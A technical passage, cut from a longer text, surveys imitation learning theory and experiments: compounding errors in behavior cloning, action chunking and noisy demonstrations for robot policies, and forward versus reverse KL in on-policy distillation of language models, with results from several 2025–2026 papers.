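In system A, x₁ would grow by half at each step without its link to x₂. The recorded action cancels that link, so a learner that copies the action needs another way to keep x₁ from growing. Suppose it adds a·x₁ to u₁. The loop then multiplies x₁ by 1.5 + a in system A and by a − 0.875 in system B. Stability requires a between −2.5 and −0.5 in system A and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system B, so no single value stabilizes both. The value of a that limits growth best across both systems, −0.3125, still multiplies the size of x₁ by 1.1875 per step in either one, or by about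 5,400 over 50 steps.

### Exponential growth with the horizon

This happens only if there is a small error in x₁. In the full construction, half of the episodes start in a different region, where the right action follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate. The demonstrator lands exactly on zero and stays there, but the learner lands slightly to one side along x₁.

Let ε_n be the size of the error in the actions, on the demonstrator's states, that a good learner can reach with n recordings. The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues is that for every learning method there is a case in which the expected loss in total reward over T steps is at least a constant times

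min{1.05^T · ε_n, 1/(ML²)}.

The demonstrator and the dynamics are deterministic and smooth, and the dynamics are incrementally stable both in open loop and under the demonstrator's control. The learner isn't given the dynamics and can't try out actions in the system. Its policy must be "simple": the action depends only on the current state, the mean action has slope at most L and curvature at most M as a function of the state, and any random noise is the same in every state. The theorem holds however the policy is trained, so it covers offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings that include rewards, as well as cloning.

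The factor 1.05^T is 11 at 50 steps, 132 at 100 and about 17,000 at 200. If ε_n shrinks like 1/n, the learner needs twice as many recordings for every 14 extra steps. The bounds for discrete actions grew only in proportion to T or T². The growth stops at 1/(ML²), so a policy that changes very sharply can avoid the bound. Simchowitz and colleagues show that policies with memory, or with noise that depends on the state, can also avoid it in this construction. A learner that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies with a stable loop.

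If the open loop is unstable, then on some systems every method that only has recordings of the demonstrator has a loss of order 2^T · ε_n, up to a fixed limit, even when the demonstrator's closed loop is stable. The number of dimensions the proof needs grows with log T and is about 37 for 50 steps. In one dimension, a cleverly designed policy can still avoid the exponential growth in loss.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on the system behind their main theorem. During training, the error on held-out recordings fell while the deviation in actual runs rose. Over long runs, random actions kept the system closer to its target than any trained policy did, because the system is stable without feedback and random actions don't react to deviations.

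### Acting in blocks

Many robot policies use *action chunking*, which means they predict a block of future actions from one observation and execute several of them before taking another. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that action chunking removes the exponential growth if the open loop is stable and the blocks are long enough.

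A one-dimensional example shows how. Suppose the system is x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t, so deviations halve at each step when u = 0. The learner's policy is u = 0.7x, and its model of the system has −0.5 in place of 0.5. Under this policy, each step multiplies deviations by 0.2 in the model but by 1.2 in reality. Now suppose the learner plans two actions at a time. The model predicts that the state after the first action will be 0.2x, so the planned actions are 0.7x and 0.14x. The real state goes from x to 1.2x and then to 0.6x + 0.14x = 0.74x. Over 50 steps, a deviation grows about 9,000-fold with single actions and shrinks to less than a thousandth of its size with blocks of two.

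The second action of each block doesn't respond to the deviation that the first one caused, which gives the system time to settle by itself. The theorem requires the learner's policy to be stable in its own model, but the model can be wrong. The total squared deviation from the demonstrator's path is then at most a constant times the total squared error in the actions, and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon. The required block length grows only logarithmically in constants such as C and L.

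The robot must execute the block it predicts, because predicting twenty actions and using only the first leaves the closed loop unchanged. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of actions predicted and the number executed separately on Tool Hang, a simulated task from the Robomimic benchmark, with 100 demonstrations. Executing slightly longer blocks drastically improved success, whereas changing the number of predicted actions had only a small, temporary effect.

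Blocks of actions make errors worse if the open-loop system magnifies deviations, because the errors then grow uncorrected until the next observation. Many robot arms avoid this because their actions are target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to each target. The policy therefore acts on a stable system, made up of the arm and its controller.

### Noisy demonstrations

When the open loop is unstable, the recordings themselves have to change. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple way to do this:

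1. Record some of the demonstrations normally.
2. In the others, add random noise to each action before the robot executes it.
3. In the noisy demonstrations, store the action that the demonstrator intended, without the noise.
4. Train on both sets together by ordinary cloning.

In the example of the car in its lane, noise pushes the car off centre, so the recordings include the demonstrator's corrections, −0.2x. The learner needs only a rough estimate of these corrections, because any response between −0.1x and −2.1x gives a stable loop.

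Simchowitz and colleagues had already proved that errors in cloning don't grow exponentially if the demonstrator's states are spread out smoothly in all directions. Zhang and colleagues show that noise doesn't have to reach every direction. Noise and errors both enter through the actions, so noise moves the state most in the directions in which errors would grow most. Their result assumes that the demonstrator's closed loop is stable and that the dynamics and policies are smooth.

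The learner needs the normal demonstrations because noise also shifts the average path when the dynamics are nonlinear. If it trains only on noisy recordings, its error on some tasks depends on the size of the noise, and more data hardly reduces it.

Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't need to run the learner or go back to the demonstrator for more labels. On a simulated half-cheetah, it did about as well with enough noise as methods that do both. In a process with an inescapable ditch, it would be no safer than DAgger, because the noise could push the demonstrator into the ditch.

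### Testing why blocks help robots

The theory explains why blocks *could* help even when the demonstrator is perfectly consistent. Human demonstrators aren't consistent in this sense, and in 2026 two groups tested whether the theory gives the main reason blocks help in practice.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and four tasks from Robomimic. Their policies were diffusion models, which turn random numbers into actions by gradual refinement. They compared four ways of acting:

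- a single action from the current observation;
- a block of actions from one observation;
- a single action at every step, predicted from an observation a fixed number of steps old;
- the same, but with a delay drawn at random at every step.

The table gives success rates in percent, with the best block length or delay for each task set.

| Tasks | Single action | Block | Fixed delay | Random delay |
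|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A policy with a fixed delay makes a new decision at every step, so it has as many chances to go wrong as a single-action policy. Its successive actions also come from different predictions. It still did better on Libero-90 than a policy that executes actions in blocks, so neither fewer decisions nor a consistent plan can be essential to good performance there.

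Part of the explanation is that people pause, as when a demonstrator opening a drawer stops at the handle for several steps before pulling. The current image doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, but an image from before the pause shows when it should end. On average across Libero-90, an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action best. But Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between the strength of this effect in a task and how much blocks of actions improved success. In several tasks, single-action policies predicted the recorded actions about as well as the other policies but failed more often, which suggests compounding errors.

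They also prove that acting on old observations can reduce the compounding of errors. Suppose neither the dynamics nor the policies magnify a difference. A deviation e can still persist in the state and also change the next action by e, so it can double at every step, and a single-action policy can lose on the order of 2^T times its prediction error. With a block or delay of k steps, the deviation can grow by a factor of k + 1 over k steps, which gives (k + 1)^(T/k). For T = 100 and k = 10, this reduces the factor from about 10³⁰ to about 26 billion, which is still too large for the guarantee to be useful. Zhang and colleagues get a bound without T because they assume that the open-loop system shrinks deviations.

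On Robomimic, a fixed delay recovered only part of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to *implicit ensembling*, in which a block policy learns to predict the same action from many different delays and becomes more robust by using all of them. Random delays also worked, which supports this explanation, since they use the same trained network but never execute a block. The explanation fits less well with the result of averaging the predictions from different delays, which matched the recordings better than blocks did but succeeded on only 42.2% of Tool Hang attempts. Better prediction of the recorded actions therefore can't be the whole reason, and Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the randomness itself is important.

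In a repeat of the comparison, a real Franka arm put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster and put sushi in a cup. Each task had 50 demonstrations, and each method had 50 attempts per task. With the robot acting 15 times per second, single actions did poorly, a fixed delay did better, and random delays did as well as blocks or better. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies no longer matched blocks, perhaps because people don't revise their movements that often.

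### Interactive corrections as a test of compounding errors

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared policies trained on human demonstrations with policies trained on demonstrations from a program that had no memory beyond what the learner could observe. Each policy took the two most recent frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and the robot executed between 1 and 15 of them before the policy received new frames. In four simulated tasks, policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded most often when the robot executed several actions at a time, but those trained on the program's demonstrations did best when it executed only one.

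In a task of screwing a leg onto a table, the advantage of longer execution returned when the program was given hidden plans, pauses of varying length and repeated attempts at alignment. A learner with two frames of context often kept realigning the leg without inserting it, because those frames didn't show how many attempts it had already made.

If blocks help mainly by limiting compounding errors, they should be less necessary after training on corrections. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the same task with three rounds of a DAgger variant, starting from 200 demonstrations and repeating the procedure separately for each of five execution lengths. In each round, they ran the policy until it had failed 50 times, and a person marked the moment each failure began. The program took control from that moment, and they added 40 successful corrections to the training data.

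The corrections slightly favoured shorter execution when the demonstrator had no memory, and produced no noticeable shift when it had memory. The corrections reduced missed insertions but not the endless realignment. This is strong evidence that compounding errors weren't the main reason for executing several actions in this task, but it doesn't rule them out in other tasks. Corrections from a demonstrator with hidden plans are also ambiguous to a learner that sees two frames, so more rounds of correction can't remove the resulting error.

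The amount of data also matters. With only 100 demonstrations from the program without memory, executing four actions at a time worked best. With 200 or more, longer execution no longer had an advantage. This may explain part of a disagreement over Tool Hang, where Zhang and colleagues found that blocks help even when the demonstrator has no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that there were too few demonstrations, or that keeping only the successful ones distorted the data, since the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time. Lazzati and colleagues had 50 demonstrations per task on Libero-90 and on the real arm, so compounding errors may well matter more there than in the correction experiment.

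If missing memory is the problem, giving the learner more frames should help and should also let the robot react to every new observation. With 1,000 demonstrations of the table task, the best policy with 12 to 20 frames succeeded in 93.2% of attempts and executed fewer than four actions at a time. The best policy with two frames succeeded in 90.6% and executed six at a time. Each figure comes from 500 attempts, so chance could explain this gap.

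On two real tasks, the best number of actions to execute at a time fell from eight to two when the context grew from two frames to eight. With each context at its best setting, the longer one raised success from 75% to 90% in shaking a single pill out of a bottle, and from 80% to 85% in sliding a slip of paper into a small bag. Those improvements are uncertain because each setting had only 20 attempts. The effect of context is clearer when the robot always executes two actions at a time, where the extra frames raised success from 50% to 90% with the pills and from 60% to 85% with the paper.

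## Language models trained to copy a teacher model

Unlike some robot policies, which fail because they receive only the last few frames, a language model receives all the text so far each time it generates a *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The text so far is therefore the state, the next token is the action, and the next state is the same text with that token added. Training one language model to copy another is called *distillation*. The demonstrator is called the teacher, and the learner is called the student.

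Every token makes the text longer, so no state recurs within an output and there is no useful stationary distribution. Mixing can't help either, because two texts that differ in one token never become the same text again. The function g from the long-run argument therefore stays at 1 until the output ends, and summing it over T tokens gives an amplification factor of T.

A language model can't erase a wrong token, but it can still earn the reward. For example, it can write a wrong intermediate result, correct it two lines later, and reach the right final answer. One wrong token may therefore reduce the reward only slightly if the demonstrator writes the rest of the output, which is all that recoverability requires. Whether this holds depends on the task and is hard to know in advance, so most of the theory compares the probabilities of whole outputs instead.

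### Adding up divergence over tokens

The probability that the learner writes a given output is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens, and the same holds for the demonstrator. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is therefore a sum over tokens. Given a prefix s_t, the learner draws the next token from π_L(·|s_t), so the average log ratio at that step is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Averaging over the learner's outputs gives the *chain rule*,

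KL(P_L‖P_D) = Σ_t E_L[KL(π_L(·|s_t)‖π_D(·|s_t))].

This is the *reverse KL*. Averaging over the demonstrator's outputs gives the *forward KL* in the same way:

KL(P_D‖P_L) = Σ_t E_D[KL(π_D(·|s_t)‖π_L(·|s_t))].

Both are equalities, with no amplification factor. Each already includes the shift in prefixes, because the policy that is the first argument of the divergence also generates the prefixes.

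Suppose that the reverse KL is 0.0001 nats per token and that an output has 1,000 tokens. The total KL is 0.1, so by Pinsker's inequality the TV between whole outputs is at most √0.05 ≈ 0.22. If the reward for an output lies between 0 and 1, the learner's value is within about 0.22 of the demonstrator's. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each token first gives a TV bound of about 0.007 per token, which adds up to 7 over 1,000 tokens. That bound is useless because TV can't exceed 1. Pinsker's inequality takes a square root, so for an output of T tokens the bound grows with √T if we sum the KL first, rather than with T.

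Even the better bound eventually becomes uninformative. At 0.0001 per token, the total reaches 2 after 20,000 tokens, and the bound on the gap is then 1.

Total variation distance is symmetric, so a small forward KL gives the same guarantee. Ordinary cloning of recorded outputs reduces the forward KL. Foster and colleagues proved that cloning's guarantee need not get worse with longer outputs if the learner's model class can represent the teacher (realizability). These guarantees alone don't explain why training on the learner's own outputs should help.

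### When the learner can't copy everything

One reason to care about the direction is that small models can't reproduce everything a large one does. Suppose that the demonstrator solves a problem by method A or method B, with probability ½ each, and that both always work. The learner can copy A perfectly but gets lost whenever it starts on B. Let a be the probability that it chooses A, and let F and R be the forward and reverse KL of the rest of the output after B. The totals are

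- forward: ½ log(1/(2a)) + ½ log(1/(2(1 − a))) + ½F;
- reverse: a log(2a) + (1 − a) log(2(1 − a)) + (1 − a)R.

The forward KL is lowest at a = ½, however large F is, because half of the recordings use B whatever the learner does. A learner that minimises it therefore fails half the time. The reverse KL is lowest when (1 − a)/a = e^(−R). With R = 5, a learner that minimises it chooses B in 0.7% of its outputs, so it almost never fails. Pinsker's inequality still gives an upper bound of 0.59 on this learner's loss, because the learner avoids half of what the demonstrator does.

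The direction of the KL divergence also matters when a learner has several demonstrators. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that minimising the average forward KL gives a weighted arithmetic mean of the demonstrators' output probabilities, while minimising the average reverse KL gives a weighted geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. When training should also preserve the learner's existing abilities, the paper treats the original learner as another demonstrator.

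In one example, a question has ten possible answers, one of which is right. An expert with weight 0.9 gives the right answer with probability 0.99, and a second demonstrator has weight 0.1. Both spread their remaining probability evenly over the nine wrong answers.

| Second demonstrator's probability for the right answer | Forward KL: learner's probability | Reverse KL: learner's probability |
|---|---|---|
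| 0.1 (a uniform guess) | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0.89 | 0.06 |

An uninformative demonstrator has little effect on the geometric mean, but one that assigns the right answer a probability near zero can outweigh the expert. Probabilities like 10⁻²⁰ are ordinary for long texts, because twenty tokens with probability 0.1 each already give a probability that small.

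Di and colleagues add a case in which longer outputs alone make the learner worse. The expert chooses the right first token with probability 0.99. It then writes predictably if that token was right and at random if it was wrong. The second demonstrator chooses every token uniformly at random. The geometric mean gives more weight to prefixes with many roughly equal continuations, so the learner's probability of the right first token falls from 0.98 for one-token outputs to 0.11 for outputs of 100 tokens. With the arithmetic mean, the probability is 0.94 at any length.

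### On-policy distillation in use

*On-policy distillation* trains the learner on its own outputs while the demonstrator scores every token. A 2025 company report, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, describes a simple version:

1. The learner writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The demonstrator reads each answer once and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token earns log π_D − log π_L as its reward.
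4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and the others less likely.

The average reward at a prefix is the negative of the reverse KL there. However, the update credits each token only with its own reward and ignores the token's effect on later prefixes. According to the report, counting later rewards is more correct mathematically but brought no improvement.

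This shortcut changes what the method optimises. In the example with two methods, the penalty for choosing B appears only in later tokens. An update that omits this penalty leaves the learner choosing B half the time, as forward KL does. The length effect in the example of Di and colleagues also disappears, since it too comes from later tokens. The arguments about whole-output reverse KL therefore can't fully explain how this method behaves. The method still trains the learner on the prefixes it will meet in use.

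Thinking Machines tested on-policy distillation on competition mathematics. Cloning 400,000 recorded answers first brought Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters, to 60% on the AIME'24 problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts, then raised the score to 70%. Thinking Machines did not run the additional cloning needed to reach 70%, but estimated from the earlier gains that it would take about 2 million prompts. By that estimate, on-policy distillation needed 9 times less computation if the recorded answers already exist, and about 30 times less if they still have to be produced.

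The developers of the Qwen3 models had earlier reported results for the same recipe, cloning first and on-policy distillation second. Thinking Machines quotes these figures from their technical report:

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 55.0% | 55.6% | – |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Cloning, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

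Most of this saving comes from denser feedback. Reinforcement learning on final answers gives the learner one signal of success or failure per output, while the demonstrator scores every token. However, the 1,800 hours don't include training the demonstrator.

Thinking Machines ran an experiment that bears more directly on the use of the learner's own outputs. It sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and trained the same model on them by ordinary cloning. The learner and demonstrator started out identical, so there was nothing to learn, yet instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. This is probably because each finite batch differs by chance from the model's own distribution, so every update changes the model slightly, and the sampled answers then no longer match what it writes. A fixed demonstrator that scores fresh outputs should move the model back toward the demonstrator's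 distribution.

The company used on-policy distillation to recover most of the instruction following that a model had lost in further training. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal documents and chat raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as demonstrator then raised instruction following to 83% and the document score to 41%.

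### Demonstrators that make random mistakes

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, give a different reason to train on the learner's outputs. They assume a noisy demonstrator that, at each step, follows a good policy with probability 1 − ν and draws the token from some noise distribution with probability ν. The learner should match the good policy rather than the noisy demonstrator.

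Recordings are then a poor source of information about the good policy. If that policy is deterministic, the probability that a recording follows its path for t steps without noise is (1 − ν)^t. In the worst case, nothing after the first error gives any information about that path. Learning the last token of a 100-token answer at 20% noise would then take billions of recordings, because only about one in five billion gets that far without an error.

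If the learner writes the prefix, earlier noise in the demonstrator doesn't matter. The learner can keep the prefix correct, and the demonstrator's next token is then correct with probability at least 1 − ν, however long the prefix is.

Sriraman and colleagues state the results in terms of h², the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's outputs and those of the good policy. Omitting constants, the number of outputs needed is log|Π| times one of these factors (for recordings, |Π| is divided by the allowed failure probability):

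- recordings, with known noise: (1 + νK)(1 − ν)^(−T−2)/h²;
- the learner's outputs, with known noise: T²/((1 − ν)²h⁴);
- the learner's outputs, with unknown noise but a deterministic good policy: 1/((1 − ν(1 + m))²h²).

K is an upper bound on the ratio of a token's probability under the noise to its probability under the policies being compared, counting only tokens that those policies use. For deterministic policies, K is 1. Without such a bound, the factor for recordings is still exponential in T.

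The number m is the largest probability that the noise gives to any token. The third result requires ν(1 + m) < 1, for a simple reason. The right token keeps a probability of at least 1 − ν, and noise can give a wrong one at most νm. If the first number is larger, the right token is still the most likely one, and the learner can identify it without knowing the noise. (When only an upper limit on ν is known, that limit takes the place of ν.)

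With 20% noise spread evenly over seven tokens, K = 1 and h² = 0.1, the factors are:

| Source of outputs | 31 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings, known noise | 19,000 | 92 billion |
| Learner's outputs, known noise | 150,000 | 1.6 million |
| Learner's outputs, unknown noise | 17 | 17 |

The general guarantee for the learner's outputs is worse than the one for recordings at 31 tokens and becomes better only above about 40. An exponential eventually exceeds a polynomial, but that doesn't settle which method is better for a short task. The third result shows a benefit at any length because it uses the fact that each step has one right token.

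In the first experiment, a one-layer network had to add 31 digits modulo 7, one per step, and write down each running total. The noisy demonstrator replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time until its first wrong total, after which it wrote only random digits. A recording had no errors with probability 0.0029, and on average it contained about five correct totals before the first wrong one.

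Sriraman and colleagues compared cloning with four on-policy methods. In the two standard methods, the learner samples its tokens at random. In the other two, which they call NAIL, the learner always writes its most likely token. Each pair had one version that used forward KL at each prefix and one that used reverse KL. With noise, both NAIL versions reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and both standard versions had learned nothing after a million outputs. Without noise, cloning learned fastest.

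Training on the learner's outputs was therefore not enough by itself. A learner that copied this demonstrator exactly and sampled its tokens would make errors as often as they appear in the recordings. Its prefixes would nearly always contain a wrong total, after which the demonstrator's answers are random. Choosing the most likely token removes the noise, because the right digit still has a probability of 0.83. The setting is deliberately extreme, because real models don't produce purely random output after a single error.

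The second experiment used GSM-8K, a set of school-level word problems. The demonstrator was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the learner was a Gemma 3 model with 270 million that started at 9.09% accuracy. The demonstrator had 59.89% accuracy when sampled at temperature 1, its usual setting, and 0% at temperature 4, which flattens the probabilities.

With the usual setting, all four on-policy methods clearly beat cloning, and the two that used forward KL reached about 40%. This demonstrator has little noise, so the difference is probably due to the learner's smaller size. At temperature 4, cloning and the standard on-policy methods scored about zero. According to the main text, only the reverse-KL version of NAIL had any success, but in the appendix both versions finish above the learner's starting score.

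Changing the temperature never changes which token is most likely. The demonstrator had 0% accuracy at temperature 4, but if it had always written its most likely token, its answers would have been the same as at temperature 1. The experiment shows that the learner can recover information still present in the token probabilities, but it provides little evidence about a demonstrator whose most likely tokens are wrong.

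### What the demonstrator reveals

Reverse KL averages over the learner's outputs, so it seems to need outputs that the learner wrote. Liu and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Suppose that no candidate policy makes any output more than e^B times as likely as the demonstrator does. Then N outputs are enough to bring the reverse KL down to the order of

B · (L* + log(|Π|/p)/N)

with probability at least 1 − p, where L* is the reverse KL of the best candidate. If the demonstrator reveals its full distribution at each prefix, this holds whether the demonstrator or the learner writes the outputs, and no method can improve on both terms in general.

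For recordings, the method sums the reverse KL over the prefixes of each recording, caps each total at 1, and picks the candidate with the lowest average total. Without the cap, a single recording that enters states a good candidate would never reach could rule out that candidate. T does not appear in the bound, but B can grow with T. If a candidate can be twice as likely as the demonstrator to write each token, B can be as large as T log 2.

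If the demonstrator provides only the probability of the token actually written, as in the version that Thinking Machines used, recordings still achieve the same rate, but learning from the learner's own outputs can require more samples. Ignoring logarithms, the increase is by a factor of up to the number of possible tokens, the number of candidates or e^B, whichever is smallest. For example, if the demonstrator gives one of 100,000 possible tokens a high probability, a recording is likely to contain that token straight away, while a learner that receives the score of one token at a time may have to try thousands before finding it.

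These results weaken the case that training on the learner's outputs is better in principle. However, they cover only clean demonstrators, and the methods score every candidate in a finite list, which is impossible for a neural network. Liu and colleagues leave practical versions and tests to future work.

### High agreement on bad outputs

Learners also have difficulty finding the right token in practice. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang of the action-chunking results) calculate how one update changes the learner's probabilities. Each token's probability changes in proportion to its current value, whether or not the learner wrote that token. If the learner almost never uses a token, its probability therefore hardly changes, even if the demonstrator strongly prefers it. The learner's most likely token loses probability to other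 tokens that may be no better.

In one case, the learner was Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the demonstrator was Qwen3-8B. The two models use different special tokens to end an answer. Training suppressed the learner's end token without teaching it to use the demonstrator's, so the learner stopped ending its answers, which grew longer and began to repeat. Giving both models the same end token, or leaving end tokens out of the update, fixed the problem.

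The models still agreed closely while this happened. Zhang and colleagues had the demonstrator continue texts that the learner had begun. The demonstrator rarely repeated itself when it started from the original prompt, but it often did when it started from a prefix near the beginning of a repetition. Once the learner's text loops, the demonstrator also predicts more looping, so its scores don't penalize the learner for continuing. Ross and Bagnell's cliff example has the same structure.

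This is consistent with the chain rule, which applies to the total KL rather than the average per token. If the demonstrator would end the answer with probability 0.999 and the learner continues instead, that one step adds at least 6.9 to the total reverse KL. Over an output of 10,000 tokens, it adds only 0.0007 to the average. A learner's average KL per token can therefore be close to zero even when its total KL is too large for the bound on its value to be useful.

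The same thing can happen on a smaller scale within an argument. In an example from Thinking Machines, a learner answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan by counting the cubes without accounting for melting. The demonstrator, which solves the problem on its own, gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not give a low score to the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from the text before it.

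According to Di and colleagues' summary, other 2026 studies found related failures. Li and others observed that the demonstrator's guidance helps less on long prefixes written by the learner, and that instability starts at late tokens and spreads to earlier ones. Wang and others found model pairs for which wrong answers earn a higher average reward per token than right ones. Ziheng and others stopped the learner's outputs early, which made training more stable.

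Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the update by replacing the usual reward with forward KL where the learner gives little probability to tokens the demonstrator prefers. Forward KL raises a token's probability at a rate set by the *demonstrator's* probability for it. On four sets of competition problems, average accuracy rose from 15.8% to 18.1% for a learner with 1.7 billion parameters, from 25.0% to 27.5% with 4 billion, and from 28.4% to 30.1% with 8 billion. Each training step took 2.5% to 6.8% longer. Using forward KL at every prefix did no better than using it selectively. The gains are modest, and cloning some of the demonstrator's answers beforehand addresses the same problem by making the demonstrator's preferred tokens likely enough to learn.

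Always choosing the most likely token removes the demonstrator's random errors but not its consistent ones. If the demonstrator's most likely token is wrong, a better copy makes the same error more reliably. Every guarantee based on KL still holds in that case, because KL only measures how far the learner is from the demonstrator.

### Agents that act over many turns

A language-model agent runs a command, reads the reply, and decides what to do next, so its state includes text that neither model wrote. Given the same history and command, the environment's reply has the same probability whichever model issued the command, so the replies cancel from the ratio of the two models' trajectory probabilities. The chain rule therefore still applies, and the total KL is still a sum over the tokens that the policies write.

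Length is a bigger problem over many turns than in a single answer. At a reverse KL of 0.0001 per token, fifty turns of 1,000 tokens add up to a reverse KL of 5. The bound on the gap is then 1.6, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. Restoring the earlier bound of 0.22 would require a reverse KL of 0.000002 per token.

DAgger's guarantee may suit agents better, because it depends on how much reward is lost when the learner makes one mistake and the demonstrator then takes over. The demonstrator can recover from a mistyped search by searching again, but if the learner deletes the only copy of a file, the whole task can fail. Counting disagreements is a poor way to measure lost reward, because two models can issue the same command with differently worded explanations, and so disagree on nearly every turn without losing any reward. AggreVaTe's cost labels avoid this problem,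 but they require the demonstrator to finish the task from many intermediate points.

The theorems of Sriraman and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues allow the environment to respond randomly, so they cover agents as well as single answers. But Sriraman and colleagues tested only tasks in which the model writes one text and stops. Of these, the noisy adder is closest to an agent's situation, because one early error makes all later advice useless.
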